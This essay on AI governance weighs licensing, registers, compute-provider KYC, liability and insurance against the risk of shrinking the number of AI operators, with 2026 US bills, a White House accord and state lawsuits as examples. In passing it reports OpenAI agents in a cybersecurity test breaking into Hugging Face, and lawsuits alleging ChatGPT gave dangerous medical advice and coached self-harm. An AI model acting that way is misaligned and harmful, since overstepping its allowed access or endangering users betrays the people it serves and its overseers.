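# Keeping AI operators accountable without reducing how many there are

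## What it takes to hold an AI operator to account

An AI operator is the person or organisation that runs an AI system and decides what it is for, whether or not they built it. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website and a hospital that sorts X-rays with somebody else's software are both operators. Holding an operator to account means that when the system does harm, a public authority can find out who is responsible and make them pay, stop or change what they do. Governments have familiar tools for this, such as licences, official registers, identity checks and duties to report accidents. Complying with them costs money, which tends to burden small firms most, so rules that hold operators accountable may also reduce the number of operators.

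### Four firms behind one chatbot

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the layers behind ChatGPT. The application used a model, GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud, Azure, on processors that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese firm TSMC made. OpenAI was both the operator and the developer, meaning the firm that trained the model. Microsoft was the compute provider, a firm that rents out the chips on which others train or run their models. Anthropic and OpenAI still rented most of their computing power from cloud companies in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

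The roles are split among more firms when the model is open-weight, which means that anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot for questions about medicines. The model is Llama, developed by Meta, which may not know that the chatbot exists. The pharmacy doesn't have the hardware to run Llama, so it pays a specialist firm, called a host, to run the model and send back the answers. The host rents its chips from a compute provider. The pharmacy is the operator because it chose the model, wrote the chatbot's instructions, decided who may use it and can take it down.

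One company can also fill every role. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers (computing hardware, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications) and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Alibaba and several other large companies work in most or all of them.

The law does not always use these words the same way. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "operator" to cover providers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and deployers. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority and not for private purposes, and is the nearest match to the pharmacy. *Recital 83* adds that a firm with several of these roles owes the duties of each.

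### From a harm to a sanction

If a pharmacy's chatbot tells a parent to give a child three times the right dose, an authority that wants to act has to identify the operator, find out what happened, determine who was responsible for the error, and impose a sanction severe enough to matter to the operator.

Identifying the operator is easy here, since the pharmacy's name is on the website. It would be much harder if the same advice came from an anonymous site whose owner had bought access through a reseller.

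To learn what happened, the authority must first hear that something went wrong and then obtain the conversation records, which the pharmacy or the host may hold. Legislators must also decide which failures should be reported. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

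When someone tries to establish which of the four firms is at fault, they start blaming one another. For *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same test questions to rival hosts of the same open-weight models. On multi-step mathematics, eleven hosts of one version of Llama scored from 40 to 75 percent. One installation of that version did almost as well as its rivals on questions of knowledge but failed badly at multi-step reasoning, which is needed to work out a dose from a child's weight. So the fault might lie in Meta's training, in the pharmacy's instructions, or with a host that had compressed the model to save money. The host's price would not help to identify the cause, because the study found no stable relation between price and accuracy. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists this division of responsibility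 among its reasons for charting who supplies whom.

Finally, the sanction has to fall on someone with something to lose. A fine will not deter a company that can dissolve and quickly reopen under a new name, and it deters even a stable company only in proportion to the chance that someone will impose it.

These steps depend on two properties. Identifiability is whether an authority can tell which legal person is behind a given AI system or act, and it is needed to find the operator and attribute the failure. Enforceability is whether the authority can make that person comply, pay or stop, and it is needed to impose a sanction. Learning what happened requires some of each, because the authority must know whom to ask and be able to compel an answer. One property can exist without the other. A regulator may know who runs a harmful service but have no power over the firm because it is on another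 continent. Or it may order a compute provider to cut off an unidentified customer, which stops the harm but leaves the victim with no one to sue.

### Five instruments

A licence is permission that an authority must grant before an activity may begin, and that it can later withdraw. A general authorisation, its opposite, lets anyone operate under published conditions, requiring at most that they give notice first.

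An operator register is an official list of operators with their legal identities and contact details. If operators must be listed to operate, and officials may refuse to list them, the register has become a licensing system.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a supplier to verify who its customers are and sometimes to report on them. Banks have long worked under such rules, and in AI, compute providers are the obvious suppliers to put under them.

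Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about specified failures or harms within a set time. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

In a federated deployment, many independent operators run shared models under common rules, and each controls its own installation. The rules can include duties that a small firm would struggle to design alone, such as keeping logs or naming a responsible contact.

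Licences, registers and KYC rules mostly help an authority identify someone, and incident reports help it learn what happened. An authority can also withdraw a licence, which is a severe sanction. These measures help least with attribution. A complete register would give the pharmacy's address but not show whether the pharmacy or its host had caused the overdose.

A legislature can also impose duties on some firms and exempt the rest. California reserves its heaviest duties for the "large frontier developer", which the National Law Review describes as a developer that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Two other US states use the term in the same sense. The pharmacy would be exempt from these duties, however careless it was, because it has not trained a model.

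### Many firms can still make a concentrated market

Market concentration is how much of a market's business goes to a few firms. It is different from having a small number of firms, though people often confuse the two.

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split evenly among ten firms scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Suppose instead that a market has 100 firms, one with half the sales and the other 99 with about 0.505 percent each. The leader contributes 50² = 2,500 and the others together contribute 99 × 0.505², or about 25, for a total of 2,525. This market has ten times as many firms as the evenly split one but is two and a half times as concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that dividing 10,000 by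 the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. By that conversion, the market of 100 firms is about as concentrated as a market of four equal-sized firms. US competition agencies call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated.

Because the index squares market shares, it may barely change when a rule drives out small operators. Suppose a new duty closes 50 of the 99 small firms. If their customers move to the 49 small survivors, the index rises only from 2,525 to 2,551. If the customers all go to the leader instead, it jumps to about 5,675, although the same number of firms have closed. Finding out how many operators a rule has driven out therefore requires counting them, because the index measures concentration, which depends on where their customers go.

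There are reasons to care about each, and some of them conflict. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warn that if the whole economy relies on one model or a few, a single flaw spreads everywhere, and that a few dominant firms may come to capture their regulators. They also concede that a firm with few rivals may feel less pressure to rush out unsafe products. Their argument is mostly about developers. A thousand pharmacies running the same version of Llama would be a thousand operators, but they would all share that model's flaws.

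### Three ways in which rules may cut numbers

The most obvious way that accountability rules reduce the number of AI operators is by imposing fixed costs. If a safety report costs every firm $200,000, a firm with $1 million in sales spends 20% of its revenue on it, while a firm with $1 billion in sales spends 0.02%. Such costs will force some small firms to close and prevent others from opening.

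Giving officials discretion over who may enter the market can reduce the number of operators even where the paperwork is cheap. An official who can refuse applicants may refuse too many, decide too slowly, or give too much weight to the views of firms that already have permission. Vipra and Korinek list strategic lobbying among the ways incumbents could keep newcomers out.

The third route is through private suppliers. A compute provider that must verify each customer, and faces a penalty for mistakes, may find that small customers cost more to check than they bring in. It may then drop all of them, a practice known in banking as de-risking. This would put small operators out of business even though no authority had refused them.

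A fall in the number of operators does not prove that any of this has happened. Training a leading model is very expensive and serving one more user is cheap. Vipra and Korinek argue that this pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, with or without regulation. Frost and his co-authors cite research on innovative industries in which many firms leave after a phase of fierce competition. A fair test of a rule has to compare the number of firms that disappeared with the number that would have disappeared without it.

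### How many firms there are in 2026

There is already little competition to lose at the bottom of the AI industry. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which large models run, and that share alone puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration at 7,396 or more.

Cloud computing is less concentrated. Three companies hold 63 percent of the market and the index stands at 1,410, though these figures cover all cloud services, not just AI. A growing number of smaller firms also rent out AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) tracked 209 such providers in November 2025, up from 124 about a year earlier. That is a manageable number of firms to supervise under a KYC rule, though no longer a handful.

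The number of language model developers has also grown, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Only 8 of the 47 offered a model that no competitor beat on quality at its price. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to the supplier they choose, listed 67 firms that sell access to running models in its *Providers* directory in 2026, including both developers and independent hosts.

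Estimates of how concentrated model use is vary widely. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law (2026)* puts the concentration index for model services at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,290 in early 2025, as OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. The paper calls the later figure "moderately concentrated", which was right under the old American threshold of 2,500 but is wrong under the present one. Akimitsu estimates about 1,150 for July 2026, but only from traffic on OpenRouter, whose customers have chosen a service built for switching between suppliers. The downward trend is more reliable than either number. Estimates of the split between open and closed models differ just as much. In January, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cited research that gave closed models about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, whereas Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models alone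 had about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in July. The split matters because any number of hosts can serve an open model, while only the developer and its chosen partners can offer a closed one to the public.

There seems to be no count of operators, the firms in the pharmacy's position. The closest thing is a map by Cen and her colleagues, who used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations of every kind, from chipmakers to government buyers. They started their search from 36 large model providers, so a pharmacy with a chatbot would appear only if someone had written about its dealings with one of those providers or their partners. Cen and her colleagues conclude that the network is growing more concentrated, and two of their measures of inequality between firms do rise over time. But the number of equal-sized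 firms implied by their Herfindahl-Hirschman index also rises, which suggests that concentration is falling. Both can happen when many small firms join a network that has a few very large ones.

### The question and five answers

People hold roughly five views on whether a state can identify who runs an AI system and enforce its orders against them without reducing the number of operators.

- Some would require a licence of the few developers whose models are most capable, on the ground that the gravest dangers start there, and would leave most operators alone.
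- Others would let anyone operate without asking permission and make those who cause harm pay for it afterwards.
- A third camp wants every operator on a public register, with no official entitled to turn anyone away.
- Others again would identify operators through their compute providers, which are far fewer and already send them bills.
- The last group would have many independent operators run shared models under common rules, so that small firms could share the work of being accountable.

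## The case for licensing the few most capable developers

Supporters of licensing point to harms that can't be undone. If a model helps someone make and release a dangerous pathogen, a court can order the developer to pay, but the victims are still dead and the developer may not have the money. So they want an official to examine the model before anyone uses it, with the power to refuse permission.

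The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. It prevents $1 billion of damage on average, so it is well worth the money. But a developer with $50 billion to lose saves itself only $50 million on average, so it has a financial reason to skip the precaution. A licensing authority can require the precaution regardless of how much the developer has to lose.

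*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) argued for regulating the most capable AI models because dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop a deployed model from causing harm, and models spread fast once somebody publishes, steals or reproduces them. A regulator that waits until after release may be unable to recall the model. The paper proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting duties, and suggested licences as one way to enforce the standards. Its authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

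Two of those companies had already asked for licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Later that month Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* called for licences for highly capable models and the data centres that run them. The federal government then lost interest in licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a federal government so worried about overregulation that it opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. By the end of 2026 licensing was back before Congress.

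Supporters also make the practical argument that a regulator could get to know every one of these developers well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts their number at roughly five.

### From application to withdrawal

A licensing law needs a trigger that determines who must apply and when. Legislators usually pick a measure of size, such as the computing power used in training or the developer's spending on research. If developers need a licence only to release a model to the public, they can use it internally without one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as the evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A rule about public release would not have applied to the test.

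The developer then applies for a license. It must name the legal entity responsible for the model, describe what the model can do, and provide evidence that the model is safe enough. Microsoft's 2023 proposal listed advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, and tests by experts inside and outside the company.

Either the state or private assessors must check that evidence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would use private assessors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license "independent verification organisations", and every very large developer would have to retain one. The developers themselves would not need a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with about five developers to assess, a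 government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry that doesn't exist yet.

A licence normally comes with conditions that last as long as it does, such as keeping records, securing the model against theft or leaving certain functions switched off. These conditions matter because of the first problem in Anderljung's paper. If dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, a test before release can miss them, so a regulator who looks only once will sometimes approve a dangerous model. The regulator therefore also needs to inspect after approval, with access to the developer's systems and staff.

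All of this requires staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as the agency that enforces it, which would have to keep pace with every frontier release. Congress does not always plan for this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill created its regulator in a single line of the definitions section, then gave it a long list of rules to write.

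Finally, the authority can suspend or withdraw the licence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such orders work on a closed model but do little about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so control of open-weight models depends almost entirely on the original licensing decision. If the authority refuses a licence, every host and operator that would have used the model must do without it, so a law that licenses five developers can still narrow the choices of thousands of operators.

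It would not help the authority find those operators, however. A licence for Llama would name Meta, not the pharmacy with the chatbot.

### Why there may be few developers anyway

Licensing a handful of firms looks like a recipe for keeping it a handful. Vipra and Korinek's argument about natural monopoly offers a partial defence, because it implies that the number would be small without any licence. (Korinek is also a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.)

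A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. Suppose training a leading model costs $3 billion a year, serving each user costs $10 a year, and there are 300 million users. A single developer would spend $20 per user, half of it on training. If three developers split the users equally, each would spread its own $3 billion over 100 million people, and the cost per user would rise to $40. A newcomer with 10 million users would spend $310 on each. Vipra and Korinek add that chips and skilled staff are scarce, and that one general model can do the work of many specialised ones, which spreads the cost of training over still more customers.

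The market has not behaved quite as this predicts, since developers have multiplied and OpenAI's share has shrunk. Growth may be part of the reason. In the example, with 3 billion users, the cost per user is $11 for a single developer and $13 for each of three, so duplicating the training adds only $2 per user. The number of firms that can survive depends on whether demand grows faster than the cost of training. Still, most of these developers have competitors that offer better quality at the same price, so the market seems to have only a few leaders.

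This defence has limits. Even if high costs rather than licensing have already cut the field to a few, a licence can still keep out the next entrant, and one more rival matters more in a market of five than in a market of fifty. Vipra and Korinek do not want the state to pick the winners. They ask competition authorities to keep the market open to challengers, and regulators to set standards for safety and reliability. Their argument is also about training. A pharmacy that runs somebody else's model does not pay the $3 billion training cost, so the argument does not suggest that operators must be few.

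### Three proposals in Congress and a White House accord

Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. The proposals differ on who needs permission.

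| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Before release | Developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards | Model must meet government standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
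| Who may block | Federal government | Federal government | Secretary of Commerce |

Only the MONITOR Act is a licensing law in the full sense, meaning that a developer can't release a model until officials approve it. Under a law that only lets officials block a release, the developer can go ahead unless they act in time. Waiting for approval is harder on a newcomer than on an established developer, which can keep selling its previous model in the meantime.

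The SAFE AI Act goes further than the others in some respects. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and the regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces plans for civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". According to Hashim and colleagues, the emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the act became law in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

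The federal proposals are still changing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Obernolte, who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the revised one. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again. California may act sooner. A report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned recommends giving the state the power to order emergency shutdowns, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the report's recommendations from January. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer could have to comply with both federal and state rules.

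The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

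A list of six companies is a poor substitute for a trigger, because a seventh could train an equally dangerous model without having promised anything. The accord may also understate the government's role. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that developers already seek some kind of approval before a release. Informal approval can be worse for newcomers than a licence, because they may have no published test to pass and no refusal to appeal.

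### Does easier inspection mean there should be fewer firms?

A regulator with 50 inspectors can assign ten to each of five firms, but only one to each of fifty. This is a good reason to start licensing where firms are few, but a much weaker reason to limit their number, because the state can hire more inspectors and charge the firms for them. Much of the work also depends on the number of models rather than firms, so five developers with ten models each may need as much testing as fifty with one each.

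Having few firms also deprives the regulator of the chance to compare them. Some hosts of Llama were performing badly, which He and colleagues could tell only because other hosts ran the same version and did better. With a single host, a poor score might have passed for the best the model could do. Rivals can also tell a regulator when a competitor's excuse is false.

Another concern is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, including control over who can enter the market. Five firms with billions at stake can agree on what to ask for and share the cost of lobbying, while firms that don't exist yet have no one to lobby for them.

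Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, shows how a developer can try to shape the rules. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic called the policies "sensible", but after the criticism it said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc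 (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

That is lobbying, and so far it has not worked very well. The draft would have overridden some state laws, but the three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Campaign money has had mixed results too. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that the fund reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that favour AI safety rules grew. But this regulator does not exist yet, and a regulator is easier to capture once the public has stopped watching. The people watching it may not be independent either. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted by Hashim and colleagues,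 says that Anthropic has "almost, but not entirely" captured the groups meant to hold it accountable. He names none of them, which makes the charge hard to check.

A firm can also escape control by becoming too important to shut down. When OpenAI had 65 percent of model services in early 2023, its rivals would have had to nearly triple their output to replace it. Two years later its share was 34 percent, and they would have had to increase their output by about half. When there are fewer alternatives, withdrawing a developer's licence leaves more hospitals and banks without their AI systems, so the threat to withdraw it is less believable. Fines may not be an adequate substitute. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, or about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation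 when it went public.

A regulator can make the threat of suspension more believable by making suspension less disruptive. It could suspend one version of a model and let operators go back to the previous version, if the licence requires the developer to keep that version ready. It could also require operators with critical services to have a second supplier. Both measures are easier to arrange when there are more developers to choose from.

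### A licence without a quota

A licence need not limit how many people can hold one. Anyone who passes the test can get a driving licence, whereas New York caps the number of taxi medallions, so even a perfect driver has to acquire an existing one. The argument from irreparable harm supports a safety test but not a cap on the number of licences.

Legislators can make a developer's licence work like a driving licence by publishing the criteria and entitling every applicant who meets them to a licence. They can also require officials to give reasons for each refusal, allow appeals, and forbid officials to consider whether the market needs another developer. These rules stop officials from turning away developers that meet the criteria, though they don't help a firm that cannot afford the test.

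Deadlines are harder to design. Automatic approval after a missed deadline could lead to the release of a dangerous model because an office was short of staff, while automatic refusal would let a regulator keep newcomers out by doing nothing. Supporters of licensing will generally accept the risk of automatic refusal because they fear a dangerous release more, and newcomers' chances then depend on how many examiners the government pays for. An earlier Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), stated that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", but only in a "sense of Congress" clause, which expresses an opinion and has no legal force.

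## The case for open entry and liability after harm

A licence open to anyone who passes a test still keeps out firms that cannot afford to take it. Supporters of open entry believe that nobody should need permission to run an AI system, and that courts and existing regulators should punish operators who do harm.

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, defends a version of this approach for chatbots. Because people can compare a chatbot's answers with rival chatbots and other sources, Zhang expects competition to correct much of the misinformation and bias, and considers licensing unnecessary and harmful to competition. If somebody sues, Zhang thinks the court should first confirm that the harm is real rather than hypothetical. Zhang accepts that competition does less to address privacy leaks and copyright infringement. Competition would also do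 little to protect a parent who trusts the pharmacy's chatbot and doesn't check the dose against another source.

Other critics of licensing want more rules than Zhang does, though they disagree about which.

### Cheap training and shared flaws

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a licensing law would be impossible to enforce. Malicious developers would ignore it, and the state could catch them only by watching data centres for large training runs. As training became cheaper, the state would have to watch for smaller and smaller runs. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, a model that costs $3 billion to train today would cost $68 million in seven years and about $1.5 million in fourteen. Narayanan and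 Kapoor conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most.

A delay of a few years might be worthwhile if people used it to patch software or stockpile vaccines. But a model that was dangerous when it cost $3 billion is no less dangerous when it costs $1.5 million, so supporters of licensing need a plan for what happens after the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would concentrate the market. Like Vipra and Korinek, they warn that users of the same model fail together. An attacker who finds a weakness in a model can exploit it in every application built on that model. They also use hiring as an example. Suppose ten employers each use different software, and each program wrongly rejects a good candidate 20 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model in the same way,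 the chance is 20 percent. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a flawed medical model that gives plausible but wrong diagnoses wherever doctors use it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again opposed restricting who may build advanced models, partly because such restrictions would create single points of failure. They preferred making society better at absorbing harm. Their argument supports having many models, but not necessarily many operators.

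### Standards without licences

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he says a licence excludes others and enriches its holder. Broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but by his account the industry got those expectations weakened or removed. Licences also failed to keep all unlicensed broadcasters off the air. The FCC shut down one pirate station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" too, because anyone can download a capable model for free.

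He would keep the standards but drop the licences. A new federal agency would oversee rules about the effects of AI systems and enforce them against every provider, large or small. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking doll that gave off a weak radio signal. The doll had to meet FCC limits on that signal, but the FCC did not decide who could make toys.

Licensing AI operators may be less dangerous than licensing radio stations was. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same town, so the FCC had to turn applicants away, and scarcity made the licences valuable. A safety licence with no cap on numbers would not be scarce in that way. Wheeler's point about lobbying is harder to dismiss, but it also counts against his own proposal, since firms can also lobby an agency that sets standards.

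### Market structure as the problem

Narechania and Sitaraman trace some of AI's harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, partly to a lack of competition, since customers who dislike an intrusive product have few others to choose from. The two therefore propose regulating the companies that everyone else depends on. The state could forbid cloud companies from favouring their own AI products, make it easier for customers to switch clouds, or offer public computing power. These rules would apply to a few very large companies and might help the pharmacy by giving it more suppliers.

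Narechania and Sitaraman disagree with supporters of liability about timing. Antitrust cases take years and deal with one company's conduct at a time, and meanwhile the dominant firms become harder to dislodge. Lawsuits over accidents are often slow and piecemeal too. Narechania and Sitaraman also doubt that open-weight models will bring enough competition, because whoever runs them still depends on a few suppliers for chips and cloud services.

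### How the threat of a lawsuit makes an operator careful

Suppose an operator worth $1 billion runs a system that has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. If the law makes the operator pay for all of that harm, it will pay an average of $1 million a year. Hiring someone to review the riskiest answers would cost $200,000 a year and halve the chance of harm. Because this reduces the average payment by $500,000 a year, the operator hires the reviewer even if no official requires it.

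Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified when it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. Liability is appealing because it leaves this calculation to the operator, who usually knows its own system best. Nobody has to write rules about precautions such as reviewers, and an operator whose system is harmless pays nothing.

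Strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Zhang wants courts to decide chatbot cases with the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. An operator that skipped the reviewer would fail this test.

### The operator that cannot pay

Now suppose the operator is worth only $1 million. The system and the danger are the same, but the operator can lose at most $1 million, so it expects to pay just $10,000 a year. Halving the risk still saves the public $500,000 a year, but it saves the operator only $5,000, so the operator won't hire the reviewer.

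Economists call such an operator "judgment-proof", because it cannot pay what a court says it owes. Shavell (1986) works out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that the less an operator owns, the less care it takes, and that below some level it takes none. A negligence rule helps a little, because a careful operator escapes liability. In the example, care would then save the small operator the full $10,000, still far less than the $200,000 the reviewer costs.

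Shavell adds that such firms take up dangerous activities too often. A service that earns $50,000 a year looks profitable to an operator that expects to pay $10,000 in damages, even though it costs the public $1 million. The small operator can undercut its billion-dollar rival, which has to budget for the whole $1 million. Fixed compliance costs favour large firms, but liability can favour firms with little to lose. A large firm may respond by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Some of the operators that open entry attracts may be in business only because other people bear the losses they cause.

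This objection applies only to harms bigger than the operator's assets. If the small operator could do at most $200,000 of damage, it could pay in full and would have every reason to be careful.

An operator can also escape liability because nobody finds it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this "disappearing defendant" from the judgment-proof one, a distinction that closely matches the one between identifiability and enforceability. If courts catch only one in ten wrongdoers, they can in principle restore the deterrent by multiplying damages by ten, but this has no effect on an operator that couldn't pay the original sum.

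### Insurance, bonds and richer defendants

A legislature could require operators to insure themselves against the harm they might do. Full cover for the small operator would cost about $1 million a year, plus the insurer's expenses. If the insurer can see what precautions the operator takes, it can halve the premium when the operator halves the risk, which makes the reviewer worth hiring. If the insurer can't see them, compulsory insurance makes matters worse, because the operator pays the same premium however careless it is and no longer fears a claim. Shavell points out that insurers can check for a safety device more easily than they can check how well a firm trains its staff. An insurer could confirm that an AI operator keeps logs but would find it harder to tell whether anyone reads them.

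The premium is as much as the operator owns, so it is a barrier to entry. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examines when such a barrier does damage. A company whose service will earn more than $1 million a year can borrow against those earnings to pay the premium. If the service would earn less, it may do more harm than good, and keeping the company out may be no loss. But a charity with a free health chatbot can't borrow against its users' gains, even though they might be far more than $1 million a year. Insurance laws also commonly let a firm count its own assets towards the requirement, so a rich operator can skip the insurance while a small one has to find an insurer willing to cover a new kind of risk.

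That insurer is harder to find when operators share a model. Suppose it covers 1,000 operators like the one in the example and collects $1 billion a year. If they fail independently, it pays about ten claims in a typical year, which the premiums cover. If they all run the same model and one flaw makes them all fail, it may pay nothing for decades and then owe $100 billion at once. Given that risk, an insurer will probably charge more, limit its cover or stay out of the market.

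A bond is money that an operator sets aside, or has someone else guarantee, so that victims can be paid. Letters of credit, which regulators have required from some phone companies, work similarly. A $1 million bond would stop the small operator's owners from taking the company's money out before a claim arrived, but it wouldn't make them more careful than in the example, because they would still have only $1 million to lose. A $100 million bond would cover the harm but exclude almost every small operator. Shavell objects that minimum asset rules exclude firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst. The same objection applies to a bond this large, since the average harm in this case is $1 million a year.

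Alternatively, the law could let victims claim from the developer or the host as well as the operator. Shavell finds that this works best when the richer firm can observe and control what the poorer one does. A host may be able to require logs and filters, but Meta can't supervise a pharmacy it has never heard of. If Meta had to pay for the pharmacy's mistakes, it might stop publishing its models.

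A host would also have reason to avoid small customers. If it had to pay whatever damages its customer could not, it could owe $99 million for the operator worth $1 million, or $990,000 a year on average. It would owe nothing for a customer worth $1 billion, which could cover the damages itself. The host would therefore charge the small operator more or turn it away, even if both operators were equally careful.

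### The lawsuits of 2026

Several American states tested liability in 2026 by suing OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a case against the company and Sam Altman, whom the state accuses of concealing ChatGPT's risks.

Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI says it has built protections for children and wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The states want changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026)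 reports that some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such a restriction would be close to a licence requirement, with a judge deciding whether to grant the licence.

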